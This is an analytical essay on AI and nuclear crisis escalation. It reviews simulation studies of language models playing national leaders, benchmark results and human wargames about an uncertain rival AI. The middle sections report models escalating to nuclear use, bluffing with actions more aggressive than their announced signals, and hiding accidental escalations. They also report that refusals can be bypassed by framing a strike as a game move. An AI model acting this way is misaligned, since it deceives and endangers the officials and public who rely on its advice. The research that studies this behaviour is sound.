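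One side can stop a spiral if it is restrained enough. If A answers each move at 1.2 times its intensity and B answers at 0.8 times, each pair of moves multiplies the intensity by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies away. For that to happen, B has to answer at less than 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83 times the intensity of A's move.

Automation can be dangerous without changing any of these ratios. Suppose each government takes 12 hours to choose its answer. Ten moves then take five days, which gives leaders time to telephone each other, discover a mistake or decide that the dispute isn't worth a war. If machines answer in six seconds, the same ten moves take one minute. A president who needs half an hour to assemble advisers could stop the slower exchange early, but the faster one would be over before the advisers met. Johnson (2021) argues more generally, in *Inadvertent escalation in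 the age of intelligence machines*, that less time to decide makes spirals of action and reaction unfold faster and leaves fewer options for ending them.

Automation on one side can leave human officials on the other with less time to decide. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, gave Keating an example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile and the launch fails. An AI battle management system then reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That may be the most efficient choice, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to decide whether it is under nuclear attack.

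The model leaves out a great deal. Real forces run out of missiles, so no spiral can keep growing by a fifth forever. Conflicts also don't escalate smoothly. Johnson points out that states can skip rungs of the escalation ladder or come back down, and in RAND's game the first human deaths mattered far more than the machines destroyed before them. The ratio of 1.2 is also invented, and nobody has measured the real one for any pair of armed forces.

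### Why nobody can halt trading in a war

Militaries could build their own version of the five-second pause. They can limit how many shots a system may fire, confine it to a patch of sea, or require a new order before it attacks anything on land. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official whom Keating interviewed, says such limits must at least keep a system from exceeding the authority someone has given it. The choices in Keating's game suggest that many officials would want such limits.

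Some limits also make escalation spirals less likely without the enemy's cooperation. A ship's defences that fire only at incoming missiles give the enemy no new reason to retaliate, whereas a system that also attacks the launcher gives the enemy a loss to avenge.

A pause that binds both sides is harder to impose on two navies than on traders at an exchange. Every order for a contract passes through the exchange's computers, so it can stop all the traders at the same moment, under rules they accepted when they joined. It can even cancel trades afterwards, whereas no one can undo a missile strike. No institution has this kind of control over two navies. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't stop a destroyer from firing, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

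A navy that adopted a pause on its own would have to trust its enemy to do the same. An anti-ship missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers more than three kilometres in five seconds, so a navy that guessed wrong could lose a ship and its crew. Both sides might promise to include a pause in their software, but they couldn't easily check each other's code, and either could remove the pause in wartime. Competition also discourages pauses. CNAS (2026) warns that drone swarms will overwhelm human defenders and push them to automate more, until people can no longer supervise everything the machines do and have to trust them.

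Direct talks are the nearest substitute, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for this purpose in 1963. But a hotline works only if the other side answers and the fighting lasts long enough for a call to take place. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined its request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

A pause by one side is still worthwhile when waiting does little harm. Although a ship can't wait five seconds for permission to stop a missile, a government can usually wait an hour before it bombs the base that launched it. In that hour, officers could find out whether the launch was a mistake. If it was, the other government could say so and hold its fire to show that it meant it.

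## Language models playing national leaders in nuclear crises

A government that delays retaliation to seek advice may get some of that advice from a language model. Outsiders can't see what advice real staffs get from models in a crisis, so researchers test models in fictional crises, usually in the role of a head of government.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulated conflicts with five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some of their explanations cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Developers have since replaced all five models, so newer studies are a better guide to the advice a leader would get now.

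### A tournament of 21 nuclear crises

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which describes a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear weapons and a young president who worries about looking weak. Beta has a much bigger army and an unpredictable premier who tolerates high risks. On every turn each model went through three steps:

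1. *Reflect.* It assessed the situation, its own judgement and how far to believe its opponent.
2. *Forecast.* It predicted the opponent's next action and gave its confidence in the prediction.
3. *Decide.* It announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would really do.

Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Payne could measure bluffing because each side's announced signal was separate from its action. When Claude acted at a low level of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. When its actions ranged from nuclear threats to limited nuclear use, 70% of them were more aggressive than it had announced.

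The models chose from 30 options, which they saw only as descriptions in words. Payne gave each option a number for scoring. Eight options with negative numbers are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Zero returns all forces to where they stood before the crisis, and numbers up to 100 cover diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure. Above that come ten nuclear options, including these:

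| Number | Option | What it involves |
|---:|---|---|
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 250 | Nuclear demonstration | A test in the atmosphere or a remote explosion |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | A tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of worse |
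| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Preparing an all-out strike and offering a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attacking the capital and other population centres |

After each turn, the side that had taken the action higher on the escalation scale gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A five-point lead won the game outright. Threats at 850 and 950 on the scale counted for much less until either side had used a nuclear weapon.

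Payne also added accidents. Each time a side took a nuclear action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental. A side that takes ten nuclear actions with a 10% risk each time has a 65% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Accidents happened in 18 of the tournament's 21 games. The models could have told their opponents that an escalation was unintended, and Payne's prompts invited them to consider doing so, but none did.

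### What the models did

Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table gives the share of those 14 in which it reached each level at least once.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
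| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model chose was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (about 7% of choices). Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

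The rules may be enough to explain the models' reluctance to concede. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory and move closer to defeat, and no rule rewarded the two sides for making peace. The scenarios also included repeated warnings against looking weak. In one, allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. A person trying to win would also have had little reason to concede.

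GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with deadlines. Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In these, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond threats, and it lost all four of its games against other models. The other twelve games stopped after 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in every one of these that it played, and it won six of eight. Its median highest action per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, it was behind on the last turn and wrote in its reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

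Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. In one deadline scenario, the models are warned that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". In another, defeat would destroy the government and end the nation's independence. A model might escalate in either scenario even without a time limit. The best evidence for a separate effect of deadlines comes from a third scenario, a race for mining rights with no threat to national survival. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games in that scenario. But that is only two games, and the race was winner-takes-all, which may also have encouraged escalation. Running the same story many times with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

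All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 caused two of these by accident. It picked 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1000. A few of the paper's footnotes wrongly list these as deliberate choices. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent attack. The prompt for that scenario stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so Gemini was partly following its instructions.

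GPT-5.2's choices were dangerous even without the accidents. An action at 725 means several nuclear strikes, even though the model described its plan as "strictly limited to military targets". A real government that ordered those strikes would also have to worry about accidents and its enemy's response.

### What happened in 95% of the games

Much of the press coverage reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, for example, describes at least one tactical nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 matches. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives that percentage for nuclear signals and threats instead. This matches Payne's main results, in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the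 games. Such signalling can mean no more than announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

The journalists had some basis for their version, because a later passage of *AI Arms and Influence* also gives 95% as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use (450+)". However, that range includes the options at 850 and 950, which are threats. Payne doesn't give a separate count of games in which a nuclear weapon struck a target. He mentions three occasions when a side made a strategic threat that lacked its full effect because no nuclear use had preceded it. If those were the only such cases, at least 17 of the 21 games included a real strike. The 95% figure is therefore sound for nuclear signalling but only an upper limit for nuclear strikes, which were still very common.

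### Studies that found more restraint

Payne had found something quite different six months earlier. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether models follow *prospect theory*, the finding that people take bigger risks when they are losing than when they are ahead. Five models faced military crises with three options: negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. Payne set the odds so that all three were worth the same on average:

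| Option | Chance of success | Benefit if it succeeds | Average benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Negotiate | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Match | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Escalate | 25% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The models escalated in only 13 of 965 decisions. Twelve of those came from a border dispute that Payne had translated into French. No model escalated in the English version.

Losing made the models take more risks, as prospect theory predicts. In a crisis at sea, they matched the opponent 75% of the time when the story emphasised losses and 45% when it emphasised gains. When Payne gave them the same odds in a story about a sports team that was behind in a championship game, they chose the riskiest play 86% of the time, so they weren't simply averse to long shots. Something about the military setting, or about the word "escalate", seems to have made them more cautious. But matching an opponent's moves can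 also lead to war, and each model made only one decision per crisis, so the study can't show where a series of such choices would lead.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether users could make a model less aggressive. They reused Rivera and colleagues' game, in which eight countries, all played by the same model, choose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. They picked Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

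The model's *temperature* setting controls how random its choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57%, while giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%. With the de-escalation request, the model stopped using nuclear weapons altogether, although it had seldom used them before.

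Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but they tested one small model and ran each version only ten times. They also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved any of their other goals. A low temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which would not help if that answer were an attack. If adding a sentence or two can make a model calmer, a different sentence could probably make it more aggressive.

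*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from RUSI, a defence research institute in London, describes simulated crises run by AI in which nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military operations. Most ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Decisive victories were rare, whereas most games in Payne's tournament ended in one.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, uses a very large number of single questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. About half concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, the pursuit of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop other states from getting them.

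The researchers put different real countries in the role of the state that needed advice and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They put the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight American and Chinese models five times each, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five courses:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
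- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their responses, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, had the highest rate of recommending no escalation but also the highest rate of recommending nuclear use. A staff that tried it only a few times might miss those rare recommendations and think it was the safest model.

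The models' answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. Two officers who ask the same model the same question could therefore bring a president conflicting advice, and they might not know that the model could have answered differently.

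Changing which country the models advised affected the rate of nuclear options more than adding alarming sentences did. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten to use nuclear weapons early. The alarming sentences, which described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

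The benchmark has no human results for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have been more cautious or consistent than the models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presented the work publicly in December, says AI should not make nuclear decisions.

### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap between the tournament and the benchmark comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's percentages are shares of games or of times a model led a country, while the benchmark's are shares of single answers. Even a small risk becomes large if a model takes it many times. An average game in the tournament lasted about 16 turns, which makes 32 decisions for the two sides together. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, and the decisions were independent, 48% of games would include it:

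1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

Nuclear use in the tournament was much less common, as a share of decisions, than the headlines suggest. Out of roughly 650 decisions, Payne lists 28 actions at 450 or above that left the opponent a turn to respond. Even if both sides had also finished every game at that level, the total would be about 11% of decisions. This maximum is still several times the benchmark's rate, and it includes some threats as well as nuclear use.

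The rest of the gap must come largely from differences in set-up rather than the choice of model, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions, but it reached 450 or higher in every deadline game.

Winning conditions are a likely cause of escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis and avoided war. They did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began to use nuclear weapons.

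The range of available actions may matter too. League and Dawson let their players write any move, whereas Payne's players chose from a list in which a third of the options were nuclear. Jensen and colleagues tested their own list of options by adding "None of the above" to a small sample of questions. The models chose it in 19% of the escalation responses and then usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy with a threat in reserve. Multiple-choice tests can't record such mixed answers, which a real adviser could propose.

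Wording can determine whether a model answers. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to say whether a leader should launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal therefore doesn't show how it would respond if the decision were described differently, and its moves in a game may not match the advice it would give an official who asked directly. Some of the nine also recommended a strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

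The estimates in a prompt can also change a model's answer. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin asked a model to rate from 0 to 100 whether a leader should order an invasion. Good odds of victory added about 23 points and strong support at home added about 26, while the prospect of heavy civilian deaths had much less effect. A staff officer who overestimates the odds of victory would therefore get more warlike advice.

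Panda and Reddie (2026) argue instead, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that models escalate because they learn from texts that contain a great deal about coercion and nuclear strategy and comparatively little about de-escalation. That's plausible, since historians write more about crises that turned into wars than about those that subsided. But League and Dawson's players had the same training in all three games and escalated in only one. Training could still affect how far a model escalates once someone tells it to win.

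League and Dawson admit that they can't settle the matter, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its menu. Researchers could separate the effects of the goals and the menu by running four versions of one crisis a few hundred times each, with and without an order to win and with and without a fixed menu.

### From a simulated leader to a real one

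In most of these studies the model plays a leader, but in a real crisis it would at most advise one. A model playing Premier Beta is told to be cunning and dramatic and has to act on every turn, while an adviser can list several options, point out what nobody knows or recommend waiting for another satellite pass. The benchmark is closer to the adviser's role because the model gives a recommendation, but it still can't request more information.

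Payne doesn't expect governments to let models make nuclear decisions. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He worries about decision support, where models already shape human strategists' discussions. To find out how much this influence matters, researchers would have to give real staffs a model's advice and see whether their decisions changed. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some people would follow bad advice, but the participants in those experiments were identifying aircraft.

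Games between two models are also poor predictions of wars between people. In the tournament, opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear-level actions, but this is weak evidence that nuclear threats don't work on human leaders. The scoring gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so the models had an incentive to answer a threat with a bigger one, and they had no cities to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack anything like it. He also raises the less comforting possibility that the human record is too short to show how leaders would behave under the worst pressure.

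Payne still thinks simulations could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. Cohen (2026) is more sceptical, and argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could imitate human decisions would not capture how strange people are. The Stanford comparison of experts with language models partly supports both views, since the models made many of the same choices as the experts but differed on some of the most dangerous ones. Nobody has yet published results from people playing Payne's game, which would be the most direct test.

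Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform plans or crisis responses until someone has made a case for its safety that others can audit. One of his concerns is that a model may act as both player and referee, so that its writing determines both what a country tries to do and whether it succeeds. If that model tends to write dramatic stories, the game will escalate even when the players are cautious. Matlin thinks the proper use of such games today is to find faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. On that view, Payne's tournament is valuable as a safety test of three models, even if it shows little about human leaders.

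### Synthetic foresight

Crisis scenarios written by language models might affect real crises even if nobody follows a model's recommendations. Some scholars of nuclear strategy worry about *synthetic foresight*, in which models produce so many detailed and plausible futures that leaders start to treat them as forecasts. Planners have traditionally separated forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is, from scenarios, which help people prepare for an event without implying that it's likely. A fluent scenario from a model, perhaps with a percentage attached, can also look like a forecast.

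Suppose that A's staff, worried about B's missing missile launchers, ask a model for 50 ways the week could unfold, and B fires its missiles in 20 of them. That number depends on how the staff worded the request and on what the model learned from its training texts. It isn't evidence of what B's leaders intend, and a slightly different request might have produced five attacks or 35. But an official could easily conclude that the risk of an attack is 40%.

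Officials who understand this could still be affected. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely. Staff who read about nuclear attacks every day may likewise come to think them more likely and write plans that assume them.

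AI-generated scenarios could also worsen the security dilemma. If state A raises its alert level because of its scenarios, state B's staff may enter the change into their own model, get more alarming scenarios and raise B's alert level in turn. The KGB's search for signs of an attack in the 1980s worked in a similar way, although its officers had to produce the alarming reports themselves.

This fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Carroll's volunteers were thinking about an election and had no decision to make. No experiment has yet shown that machine-written scenarios make officials more likely to order an attack. Governments were also using frightening scenarios long before language models existed, sometimes to learn how to avoid them.

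Other scholars expect models to help staffs find ways out of a crisis. Holmes and Wheeler argue that an AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand how a crisis looks to the other side, which would give them more room for restraint. For example, a staff could ask a model for five harmless reasons why B might have moved its launchers, such as repairs or a training exercise, which tired officers who expect an attack may not think of. The staff could also ask how A could test each explanation without alarming B.

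Some of the simulations support this hope. League and Dawson's players found ways out of the crisis when nobody had told them to win. In the benchmark's test of its own menu of options, 14 of 24 responses about arms control rejected the choice between cooperating and refusing, and all 14 proposed cooperating with conditions. These were sensible ideas that the experts' list had left out. The simulations don't include staff, so they can't show whether a frightened staff would listen to such ideas.

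A better experiment would give randomly chosen teams of officers the same crisis but different reading material. Some teams would read machine-written accounts of how the crisis could lead to war, some would read machine-written accounts of how it could be resolved, and some would read neither. The researchers would then compare the teams' estimates of the risk with the options they put to the president. Both measures matter because a team could become more worried about war and therefore recommend more caution.

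## Crisis games in which the rival's technology is uncertain

In most of the experiments and games so far, people had trouble with their own side's machines. The other worry is that a government might strike too early because it doesn't know what its rival's machines can do.

### When waiting looks more dangerous than striking

The logic comes from Thomas Schelling, who explained it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each might shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. It can start a fight that neither person wants if shooting first is safer than shooting second.

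A little arithmetic shows how a rival's AI could matter. Suppose B's leaders think there is a probability *p* that A will attack. If they wait and A attacks, B suffers a loss *F*. If they wait and A doesn't attack, B loses nothing. If they strike first, B suffers a loss *S*, mostly from the weapons that A has left. The average loss from waiting is *p* × *F*, so striking first looks better when:

p > S / F

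Suppose *S* is 80 and *F* is 100, in arbitrary units. The threshold is then 0.8, and B's leaders should wait unless they think an attack is more than 80% likely. Now suppose they believe that A's AI can find all their missile launchers, so that an attack would leave B defenceless and *F* would be 200. The threshold falls to 0.4, although A's intentions haven't changed, and striking first can now look better even if B's leaders think A probably won't attack. If they think there is an even chance that the AI works, the average *F* is 150 and the threshold is about 0.53.

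A's leaders can make the same calculation. Once they realise that B has more reason to strike, their estimate of the danger rises and may pass their own threshold.

The model leaves out a lot. It holds *S* fixed, but an unknown AI might also help A survive an attack and hit back. If B's leaders think the AI would double both *F* and *S*, raising *S* to 160, the threshold goes back up to 0.8. Uncertainty about a rival's technology can therefore be a reason to strike or to hold back. The model also allows only two choices, while a real government could hide its launchers, put them on alert or call A. And it treats a war that B starts as no worse than an equally destructive war that A starts, which many leaders would not accept.

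*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could stop even an AI far more capable than people from disarming a nuclear power. The paper adds that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

### A button that disarms the other player

Psychologists have turned Schelling's problem into a game for two strangers. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes the original version, by Simunovic and colleagues. Each player received 1,500 yen and could press a button within a minute. Pressing first cost that player 100 yen and the other player 1,000 yen, and it prevented the other player from hitting back. Almost half the players pressed. When only one player in each pair had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, just one player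 in 26 pressed it. Fear seems to have caused nearly all the attacks, since a spiteful player could have attacked just as easily in either version.

The 2017 experiment repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan but reduced the victim's loss to 500 yen. Pressing still cost 100 yen, so the threshold *S*/*F* rose from 0.1 to 0.2. About 19% of the students pressed, compared with about 30% in the most similar games with the higher stakes. This drop is in the direction the formula predicts, although the students also had less time. At that rate of attack, a student who waited would lose about 97 yen on average and one who pressed would lose at least 100, so most students chose the option with the smaller average loss.

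In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), two players built up earnings over many rounds, during which either could permanently disable the other. Players showed no pure nastiness but strongly feared it from each other, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. Rival governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so they may be able to build some trust before a crisis.

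These games isolate the fear of attack very well, but the players knew exactly what the other side's button did, so the games can't show what happens when a player doesn't know whether the opponent has a button or whether it works.

### An unknown AI in a fictional crisis

CSIS came closer to testing that in two crisis games in early 2023. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for Green State, which has a treaty with a small country, Orange State. Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China and the United States.

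The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. Members of one group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The others knew that Purple had military AI but not how it used the technology in its decisions. Neither group knew that Purple would escalate in every round, whatever the players did.

At the start of the crisis, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military moves and economic pressure. Purple then fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. In the last round, Purple attacked Green itself, including its early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

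| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest responses in the opening round | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-range responses in the opening round | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Preferred target in Purple's forces | Systems that support decisions | Weapons |
| Response to the large attack | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes |

Players rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians). The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly after either the missile strikes on Orange or the attack on Green. The groups also did not differ significantly in the overall forcefulness of their opening moves or in which parts of Purple's forces they wanted to hit.

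The only statistically significant difference between the groups came after the attack on Green, when the players who didn't know about Purple's AI hit back harder, though without nuclear weapons. They called this "escalating to de-escalate", or striking hard enough to persuade the enemy to stop. CSIS thinks they were using force to make up for their lack of information. They had not rated the nuclear risk any higher than the other group, so asking players only about risk would not have revealed the change in their behaviour.

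Early in the crisis, the same ignorance had made these players more eager for direct and indirect contact with Purple, partly to learn what its AI could do. They also wanted more surveillance aircraft and other sensors near Purple. Some feared that Purple would respond by sending forces, but the players went ahead because they thought the information was worth the risk. Their discussion shows how trying to reduce uncertainty could create a security dilemma.

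CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities did not affect how players managed the crisis. The games can't quite establish that, because they compared a known AI with an unknown one and didn't compare a strong AI with a weak one. With 29 players, they could also have missed a small or moderate effect. The harder response in the last round may be a fluke, because CSIS made about half a dozen comparisons and players discussed the crisis in groups, where a few persuasive people could have influenced the rest. Because Purple escalated whatever the players did, the games couldn't show whether restraint would have worked.

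### A secret weapon and a known weakness

A much larger game studied cyberweapons, which are as hard for a rival to assess as military AI. Even their owner may not know whether they will work. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, recruited 580 players in 115 teams from several locations, including the US Naval War College and Stanford in the US, as well as Argentina, Norway and Thailand. About 71% were American, and 16% said they were experts on nuclear weapons.

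Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State. In the opening scenario, an equally powerful neighbour, Other State, stirs up a revolt in a border region and declares that it now rules there. In a later, more violent scenario, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, but nobody played Other State or responded to the plans.

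The researchers randomly gave some teams an *exploit*, a secret way to cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some teams had a *vulnerability*, meaning Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's nuclear command system. The rest had both or neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words. Either attack had a high probability of success, but nobody knew how long its effects would last.

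None of the teams with only the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most likely to do so if fear of a hidden weakness makes leaders strike early.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the opening scenario | Nuclear use in the later scenario |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

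Each group had at most 30 teams, so 21% is no more than six teams, and the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. Chance less easily explains why every team that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. The exploit lowers *S*, because an enemy that can't launch its missiles can't retaliate with them. If *S* falls from 80 to 20 while *F* stays at 100, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

The exploit also made other attacks more attractive. In the later scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans included the cyberattack. Nineteen combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Many players thought the cyberattack was less escalatory than a visible strike because it was covert. But if Other State had noticed it was losing control of its nuclear weapons, it could well have concluded that a disarming attack was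 under way.

Schneider writes in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that players "wished away the uncertainty" about how long the exploit would work and how effective it would be, because they hoped it would get them out of a crisis with no good options. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were more likely to use it. Schneider expects similar overconfidence in AI, especially among new leaders with little military experience.

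Overconfidence is a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers had told these teams that the exploit would probably work, so using it didn't require much wishful thinking. The teams without an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. In the later scenario, just over 30% of them planned a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command, although nothing in their briefing indicated that they had an exploit.

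On the teams with only the vulnerability, around 60% of players said in the opening scenario that it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the later one. This restraint is not fully reassuring, because some players held back because they doubted that their own weapons would still fire. A leader with a real but less complete weakness might be worried enough to act and still able to launch. Some teams also planned to let junior commanders or machines launch nuclear weapons, which would make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of an accident.

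How much a weakness matters may depend on how a country has built its command system. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised systems are more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A government that sends every order through one headquarters could lose control of all its weapons in a single attack, which gives it more reason to act first.

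The two findings are compatible. CSIS's players used heavier conventional attacks when they didn't understand Purple's AI, while Schneider and colleagues found that a known weakness did not lead to nuclear use. In one crisis, leaders could easily escalate with conventional weapons and still not use nuclear ones. Schneider and colleagues' cyber game has a much better sample, but its players worried about a specific weakness in their own defences, whereas CSIS's players had to worry about an AI whose role they didn't know.

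### What fear and anger do to risky choices

Neither game was designed to measure how anxious the players felt. Psychologists have measured fear and risk-taking together many times, though usually with small sums of money. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and made cautious choices, while angry people were optimistic and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner attribute this to feelings of certainty and control, which usually accompany anger but not fear.

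*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people. On average, more fearful people took fewer risks and estimated risks to be higher. The correlation was 0.22, which means that fear accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Results varied widely between studies, and in a few of them frightened people took significantly more risks. Stronger fear did not reliably have a stronger effect. A later review of 28 experiments, *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), found that different emotions have different effects, but only partly as Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts.

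These findings are evidence against the idea that frightened leaders will naturally lash out. However, in a typical experiment, a cautious person can take a certain $5 instead of a 50% chance of $10. A leader who fears a surprise attack has no safe option, because both waiting and striking could end in disaster. Fear could make the leader more reluctant to gamble on an attack, but it could also raise the leader's estimate of *p*, which makes waiting look worse.

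Leaders in a crisis also tend to choose between losses, and the evidence that fear makes people cautious is weaker for such choices. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, volunteers who had looked at frightened faces made more cautious choices when the experimenters described the outcomes as gains. In Wake and colleagues' review, the average effect of fear was 0.23 for choices about gains and roughly zero for losses. Only five results concerned losses, and the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant.

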